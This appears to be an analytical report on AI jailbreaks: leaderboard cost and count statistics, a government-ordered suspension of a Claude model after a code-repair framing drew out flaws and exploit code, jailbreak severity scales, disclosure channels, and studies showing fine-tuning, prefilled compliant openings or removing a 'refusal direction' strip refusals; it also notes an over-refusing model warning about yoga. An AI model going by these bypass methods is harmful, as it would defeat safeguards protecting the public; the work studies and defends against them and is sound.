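Here c is the price of one attempt, and s is the share of attacks that pass an initial screen of eight requests. The attacker tries each attack that passes on 95 more requests, and the total of 103 is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. N is the number of attacks the attacker expects to go through before confirming one as universal, and R raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other. If a tenth of attacks pass the screen, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack on average, instead of the 103 needed to test each one in full.

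This method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. The models rank in the same order as in the announcement, but the order of the domains changes. The announcement puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24 and calls cyber its weakest domain. In the appendix, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea. The dollar figures are therefore useful for telling a weak model from a strong one, but not for estimating what a jailbreak would actually cost.

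The counts have a similar problem because the expert reused the techniques that usually work, so many of the jailbreaks counted must overlap heavily. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), adds the two sets together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok.

### What a zero is worth

A run of failed attacks limits how common successful ones can be, just as the fruitless hours did in Anthropic's trials. If a share p of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks, the chance that n random attacks include none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when

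p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so by the statistical rule of three, the share of such attacks that would succeed is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The rule only works for attacks drawn the same way, so we can't lower that bound to 0.2% by adding the 500 attacks the expert chose by hand. The expert's failures are still good evidence, since the same 500 attacks succeeded so often on Grok, but we can't convert them into a rate.

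FAR.AI's collection of techniques allows over 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of that is 300,000. The result is therefore consistent with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks in that collection for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $14,200 comes from the same rule. The team took the highest success rate compatible with a zero and calculated the average cost of finding a jailbreak at that rate. The figure is therefore an average, although the appendix describes it as the least an attacker will have to spend, with 95% confidence. If the rate were that high, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding for less. The same figure appears for every zero, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

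The rule gives no information about attacks built in other ways. Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave also co-wrote the leaderboard report. The two findings are compatible because the leaderboard finding covers a sample of combinations from one list of techniques, and attackers are not limited to that list.

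### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to batteries is that they overestimate how well defences work, because real attackers change their approach after each failure. Timm and colleagues left out every method that rewrites an attack in response to the target's answers. They accept that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They excluded them because each one needs its own search against a live model, and the team had 1,500 attacks to run. Adaptive attacks would also make models harder to compare, because each model would face different prompts. The organisers could give every attacker the same budget instead, but the results would then depend partly on how well each attacker used it.

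FAR.AI replies that it is measuring a minimum. Its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* states that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but if it fails, people can break it with familiar techniques that competitors already block. Those competitors use publicly known defences, such as filters on requests and answers and monitors that check the model's reasoning. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

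This answer works well for the models that failed. An adaptive attacker could only do better against Grok and Gemini, so the fixed attacks are enough to show that their safeguards need work. The answer works less well for the models that passed, because people who see "over $14,200" next to a model's name may treat that minimum as a measure of how secure the model is. FAR.AI's own website has evidence against that reading. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says that all models are still vulnerable and credits the improvement more to companies' investment in safeguards than to the models' growing capabilities.

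Test batteries can include longer conversations. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, says several widely used batteries understate the risk from persistent users because they send only one message per attack. It recommends a manual review of any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, uses attacks from the company's public competitions, in which people attack anonymous models and adapt their attacks as they go. In a competition held that November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About a quarter of the participants got past a model's safeguards at least once, and 2.8% of messages succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight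 model from Nvidia.

The tracker covers newer models than the four in FAR.AI's first edition. It estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

We can't compare these percentages with FAR.AI's zeros, since a success here is a single harmful answer, not a universal jailbreak. The percentages also cover only the first attempt, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. A new model may also look safer than it is, because people developed the attacks against older models.

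Both organisations have ties to the companies they rank. Gray Swan (2026) also tests models privately for AI labs, though it funds its own public tests and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release.

### How grading errors move the scores

The scores also depend on the automatic grader. Graders that look for stock phrases no longer work, as The Cognitive Revolution explains, because OpenAI now trains its models to discuss a dangerous topic while leaving out the dangerous part.

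FAR.AI's grader scores each answer on how far it complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. The grader flags an attack as successful only if the answer passes on all three. To check the grader, FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attacks, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

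With the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, we can see what this does to the threshold. An attack that really works on 80% of requests would score

0.764 × 0.80 + 0.023 × 0.20 = 0.62,

so it wouldn't count as universal. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The true number of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini is therefore probably higher than the leaderboard shows.

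The grader also missed a larger share of successful attacks in biology (33%) than in cyber (11%). At those rates, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the threshold, while a true success rate of 85% would be enough to reach it in cyber. Grader errors could explain some of the good results in biology, but not all of them, since ten attacks did reach the threshold there on Grok 4.3. The grader may miss vague answers more often than detailed ones, in which case its errors lower the best attacks' scores by less than this calculation suggests.

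The error rates are uncertain. For two thirds of the sample, the team picked equal numbers of answers that the grader had and hadn't flagged, so the share it missed in the full test could be different. The team also rechecked the answers on which the grader and the human disagreed, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody rechecked the answers on which they agreed, so this step could only make the grader look better. None of the graders, human or automatic, checked whether the dangerous information was correct.

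The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the counts. The grader missed similar shares of the successful attacks on Gemini (25%) and Grok 4.3 (23%). The human labellers found no successful attacks in 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the grader is unlikely to have missed many on their successors.

### MLCommons and coverage

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that measures how much a model's safety declines under attack. The organisers grade a model's answers to a set of plain requests, rewrite the same requests using known jailbreaks, grade the new answers, and report the difference between the two grades. This separates resistance to jailbreaks from ordinary safety, but a less safe model can get a better result. For example, a model that falls from 60% safe answers to 55% loses less than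 one that falls from 99% to 90%. MLCommons decided that its own graders weren't ready for a public ranking.

Version 0.7, from February 2026, has no scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, instead set out a way of choosing the attacks. They worry that most collections are filled with well-known tricks such as role play, while less familiar ones are rare. If a model stopped all role play but no encoded requests, a test with 90 role-play attacks and 10 encoded ones would give an attack success rate of 10%. If the next edition had 50 of each, the rate would rise to 50%, though the model hadn't changed.

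To prevent this, Maple and colleagues sort attacks by how they manipulate the model, not by the harm they aim at. Every prompt belongs to exactly one category, and the organisers sample across the categories and report results for each. Published scores will cover only a representative group of mechanisms, called Tier 1, and researchers can use two further tiers for wider testing. The scheme leaves out attacks that use other languages, span several messages, or rely mainly on social engineering. These exclusions make the test easier to repeat but remove some of the rewording methods that worked best in the laboratory, notably gradual escalation.

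Maple and colleagues withheld scores because they don't know how reliable the grader is for each kind of attack. A grader that is accurate overall could still fail on encoded answers, for example, which would make a model vulnerable to encoding attacks appear resistant. MLCommons plans a more accurate grader for version 1.0, along with more languages and a public leaderboard that names the models. This caution makes sense when models have similar scores, but it matters less for a gap like the one FAR.AI found, where the same 500 attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks on one model and none on another.

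## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

Counting jailbreaks doesn't show how serious each one is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and Anthropic's strongest public model went offline for 19 days.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with extra classifiers for cybersecurity. It released the same model without those classifiers, called Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software.

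The classifiers restricted access to a strong ability to attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the older model that handles Fable 5's blocked requests.

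Before the launch, the classifiers did well in most tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests. The bounty found no universal jailbreak, but this was less direct evidence because some participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It also began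 keeping all traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests.

Within days of the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, the hacker said that prompting with several AI agents had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. The hacker also posted screenshots and what were supposedly Fable 5's standing instructions. Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak, which would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed.

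Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a less conspicuous method. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Similar professional framings also work in laboratory experiments. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can yield a list of vulnerabilities. Fable 5 identified several, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

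After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time the US had used export controls in this way.

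It was unclear what would satisfy the White House. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 15 June Willison (2026) quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant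 jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### The safety margin

Much of Anthropic's defence depended on how it had set the classifiers. Many cybersecurity skills are "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four categories:

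| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
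| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though some requests get blocked anyway |

The safety margin is the set of low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows how this helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 by how dangerous they look. Debugging scores 10, finding a simple flaw scores 35, finding a flaw that only top experts could find scores 60, and writing ransomware scores 90. An attacker then discovers a rewording that takes 20 points off any request's score.

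If the classifier blocks everything above 50, the reworded expert-level request gets through with a score of 40. Lowering the threshold to 25 keeps that request blocked. Only the request for a simple flaw, now at 15, gets through, and the attacker could have found that flaw with other tools. However, the lower threshold also blocks defenders who ask for help finding simple flaws.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only this margin or, sometimes, requests whose purpose is ambiguous. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one harmful behaviour.

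The example assumes that a rewording lowers every score by a limited amount. Requests to repair code are a difficult case because someone who wants to fix a hard-to-find flaw and someone who wants to exploit it can send the same message. Anthropic acknowledges that for high-risk work the difference is who is asking and whether they have permission. A classifier can't check either by reading the text.

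Blocks can also come late in a long task. In an exploit-writing test run by Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. This detection rate doesn't measure how much useful work an attacker could collect before the block.

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This is good evidence that the company fixed the reported problem, but weaker evidence that the classifier blocks altered versions of the technique, since the figure covers only the original.

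Anthropic accepted more false positives in return, especially during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Before the suspension, Fable 5 had passed requests to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false-positive rate. The figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An answer from Opus 4.8 is better for the user than a refusal, but someone paying for the strongest model may still be annoyed to get the older one while debugging.

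### Did the jailbreak add anything?

Anthropic's argument against the suspension can be laid out in four steps:

1. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find some software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one.
2. Weaker models that are already available can do the same.
3. The technique therefore gives attackers nothing new.
4. Every model has some jailbreaks, so suspending one over a jailbreak that adds nothing would set a standard that no developer could meet.

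Nobody seems to dispute that the model produced this material, but Anthropic's description of it changed. Its statement on 12 June mentioned a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and its later post also mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Its description of the whole incident as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is therefore generous, even if the exploit was simple.

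The evidence from weaker models is more convincing. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. These results make it hard to argue that the output in Amazon's report was dangerous.

But a jailbreak may be able to produce more than it did in one report. If the researchers gave Fable 5 code with easy flaws, we would expect weaker models to find them too. To measure what the technique could do, someone would have to try it on tasks where the models differ, such as the Firefox test. If Fable 5 with the jailbreak succeeded about 9% of the time, like Opus 4.8, the technique would have added little. If it succeeded nearly 88% of the time, the jailbreak would be serious regardless of what it had produced for Amazon.

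Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its Mythos models, but it doesn't report a comparison of this kind in its post. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's view of the safeguards overall, but it doesn't show how far this technique could have gone.

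The directive gave no counterargument, so we have to infer the government's position from its actions. The suspension makes most sense if officials considered any bypass of such a capable model serious in itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so someone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. A working bypass three days after release is some reason to expect others, and it may be safer to suspend access before finding out how far the bypass goes.

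The UK institute's results make this worry more plausible. Its testers had already obtained answers about exploitation and, sometimes, several steps of an attack. But Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had shown it a "concerning" jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both accounts can be true only if the answers the institute obtained were harmless or easy to get elsewhere, and the published summary of its findings doesn't specify whether they were.

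Treating every bypass as serious is a problem because there will always be another one. Outside experts largely agree with Anthropic about this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers consistently find ways around safeguards. Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever solved the attacks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper that used an automated search to find strings of characters that make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

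If perfect safeguards are impossible, it makes no sense to demand them. That could be a reason to have kept Fable 5 online, or a reason to release sufficiently dangerous models only to vetted users, as Anthropic itself had decided to do with Mythos Preview in April. Choosing between these conclusions requires knowing how much a likely jailbreak would add to what attackers can already do, and in June the industry had no agreed way to measure that.

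### Anthropic's severity scale

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard way of rating ordinary software flaws.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
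- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score 0.

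The first axis takes reliability into account. If a jailbroken model reports a hundred flaws and only three are real, an expert still has to sort through them, so the gain is lower. Skill at cybersecurity is also separate from skill at prompting. A jailbreak might need an expert prompter but produce an attack that requires no knowledge of computer security.

Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

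Adding scores may seem odd, since a jailbreak that is useful and easy to find is worse than the two properties suggest separately. But adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiple. Suppose the risk R is the product of the capability a jailbreak adds (g), its breadth (b), its ease of use (w) and the ease of finding it (d). Then

log R = log g + log b + log w + log d.

Multiplying the quantities is the same as adding their logarithms. Anthropic calls the levels of its scale "logarithmic in spirit", though it doesn't derive the scale this way.

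If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. This fits the formula for R, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. A zero on any other axis doesn't stop the scoring, because a technique that is very hard to discover can still do damage once someone has it.

Graders can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough on its own, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. The rule is sensible because a company that grades its own product has an incentive to choose low scores. However, it can't prevent graders from choosing low scores for the formula itself.

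Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool that let attackers run code on other people's servers. In the example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, before any other tool could. The capability gain is above zero, so graders go on to score the other axes. If the technique works only on Log4Shell, its breadth is 0, which holds the total down. The graders could still raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and present in so much software.

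If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have better tools.

By this logic, Amazon's technique would also be rated CJS-0, provided Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered everything the technique could do. The draft scale wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether that comparison was complete, which government testers could have tried to check themselves.

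The Log4Shell example also shows a problem for responsible researchers. Someone who doesn't want to reveal a new flaw may demonstrate a jailbreak on an old one, which will score zero. To get a higher score, they would have to make the model do something more dangerous. Developers can avoid this by privately testing each reported technique on harder tasks before they score it.

A changing baseline could also lower a jailbreak's score while the total danger rises. When a company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, attackers gain less from jailbreaking a well-protected one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but many for some competitors, and an open-weight model with similar cyber skill would be even harder to withdraw. The lower score is correct if it measures only what the jailbreak adds, but a government might also want to know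 how dangerous the baseline has become.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

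| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What graders score | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; otherwise graders add it to the rest | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
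| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework treats some bypasses as more dangerous than others. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and the two measures of ease under likelihood. Each of the four is scored from 0 to 3. A technique scores 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 3 for deployment if a novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort.

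Both schemes compare what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get, which in the Forum's scheme includes services sold on the black market. Someone who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic gains little, because criminals already sell that service. If the model can produce a better attack than the ones they sell, the jailbreak gets a higher score.

The schemes differ most when the gain is small but above zero. Suppose a jailbreak helps an attacker only slightly, but works on many tasks, needs no skill and is widely available online. Under Anthropic's draft, it gets points on three axes, and the total may look alarming. The Forum's ceiling should keep the rating down. The Forum's floor prevents a low rating for a jailbreak that unlocks nearly everything but is hard to find.

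The better approach depends on how much a small advantage matters when thousands of people have it. For a rare, highly skilled attack, the Forum's emphasis on gain seems right. For routine cybercrime, a modest improvement that anyone can use may do more harm in total, and a strict ceiling could hide that harm. The Forum says that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, but it leaves such cases to companies' usage policies and the ordinary ratings for software flaws.

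### Jailbreaks that work together

Jailbreaks that are weak alone but strong in combination are hard to rate under either scheme. For example, one jailbreak might get a model to list flaws in a program while pretending to repair it. Weaker models can find the same flaws, so this jailbreak's capability gain is zero. Another might get the model to write an exploit, but only if the user supplies an exact description of the flaw, and it saves an expert little time. A novice who used one after the other might get from a program's code to a working attack, which neither jailbreak makes possible alone.

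Under Anthropic's draft, the flaw-finding jailbreak is CJS-0 and the exploit-writing one probably gets a low level. The draft allows graders to raise the level when findings link together, but scoring stops when a jailbreak provides zero gain, and the draft doesn't make clear whether graders can still raise the level after that. If they can't, the developer could mark the exploit-writing jailbreak as urgent and give the lowest priority to the flaw-finding one, though fixing either would break the chain.

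The Forum's ceiling would keep the ratings of both jailbreaks low if graders looked at them separately. To avoid this, graders would have to treat the pair as one jailbreak and measure what it adds as a whole. That would also solve the problem in Anthropic's scheme and match how an attacker would see the pair. An attacker could also avoid jailbreaking the same model twice by using a weaker model to find the flaws and the strong one only for the step that nothing else can do.

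To rate a combination of two techniques, though, someone has to know about both. If one researcher reports a technique to Anthropic and another reports one to a different company under a confidentiality agreement, perhaps nobody will ever try them together.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

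Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the new channel much better than the usual arrangements. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. But the channel offers no payment and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

OpenAI runs a paid programme for CBRN jailbreaks, much like Anthropic's. Both require a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers can't see the grading criteria. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models to tell the other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

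Google says jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe the method behind a harmful answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, much as Peng and colleagues did.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to report jailbreaks by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, along with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Even Gleave, who knows people at several companies, reports that developers argue about how severe a problem is and decide on their own when to fix it.

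Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes this worse, because a company that acknowledges a jailbreak creates a record that a victim's lawyers could use. They offer no direct evidence that this fear has kept any particular company silent. There is clearer evidence of what frustrated researchers do, since many jailbreakers already publish their findings on X. Public posts put pressure on a company to act, but they can also give attackers a working method before there is a fix.

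Some secrecy is justified because nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they are revealed, whereas a company can repair a software flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but they object to agreements that also prevent researchers from describing a jailbreak in general terms after the company has fixed it. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of the pressure it faced over Fable 5, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. The greater need for secrecy about weapons may also explain part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why a researcher can't tell a government or another affected company.

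They want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them consistently and alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while the companies fixed the problems, then get public credit and a payment. The clearinghouse could also spot combinations, because it would see findings from all the companies.

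Computer security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began handling reports of software flaws. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models to that centre. Developers can still choose whether to take part.

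## Experiments on fine-tuning away refusals

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can update the safeguards on a hosted model. But someone who can fine-tune the model doesn't need a jailbreak, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo its refusals. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models.

### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how little training it takes to remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on several sets of examples. They sent each model 330 harmful requests that weren't in the training data, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

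| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates vary because the team used different standing instructions with different datasets.)

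Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, whereas developers use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe. The ten examples were also unrelated to most of the requests that the models later answered. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that the fine-tuning removed a general safeguard and revealed what the model would have done without it, rather than adding new bad behaviour.

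The last two rows concern people with no bad intentions. A company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students may assume it still refuses everything it did before, and never check. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with refusing, much like the competing objectives Wei and colleagues described. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakened more than most.

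### The first words of an answer

One explanation for this fragility is that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made a version of Llama 2 with no safety training start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. Even a model that has never learned to refuse will usually continue a refusal once it has started one, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues that way.

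Safety training can therefore get good results just by making those opening words likely. To test whether it works this way, the team took two models and compared each one's predictions with and without safety training, token by token, on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and were similar after that.

We can write the chance of a harmful answer as a product:

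P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful rest | compliant opening).

If refusal training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will give a harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts, which looks very safe. But if anything raises the first factor to 0.9, the product rises to 0.81, even though nothing has changed in the rest of the answer.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples does this efficiently. During training, the error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token in the example. In our case, the compliant opening has an error of about 6.9 and the rest only about 0.1, so training works hardest on the opening. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. (A training step is one update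 of the model's weights.)

The explanation also suggests a repair. The team trained Llama 2 on unnatural texts in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it harmfully 42% of the time before this training and 3% afterwards. Its general helpfulness dropped only slightly. The repair worked less well against fine-tuning. The model's safeguards held up better when the new data was harmless, but harmful data could still break them.

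Later work has extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples made a model's resistance to harmful text 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. This should help against attacks that control only the opening, but the result doesn't show that the resistance survives further training.

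### A single direction

The other main explanation concerns the model's internal activations, which at any moment form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that space.

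"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model warned that yoga could be dangerous.

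An attacker can make the change permanent by editing the weights. The edited copy is usually called an abliterated model. The edit needs neither harmful examples nor fine-tuning, so a safeguard that only slows down fine-tuning may not stop it.

How well the edit works can depend on the system prompt. On one standard test, the smallest edited Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 23% of requests with Meta's default system prompt and 80% without it. For an edited Qwen model of the same size, the figures were 79% and 75%. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt, so the 80% figure is the relevant one for misuse of Llama 2.

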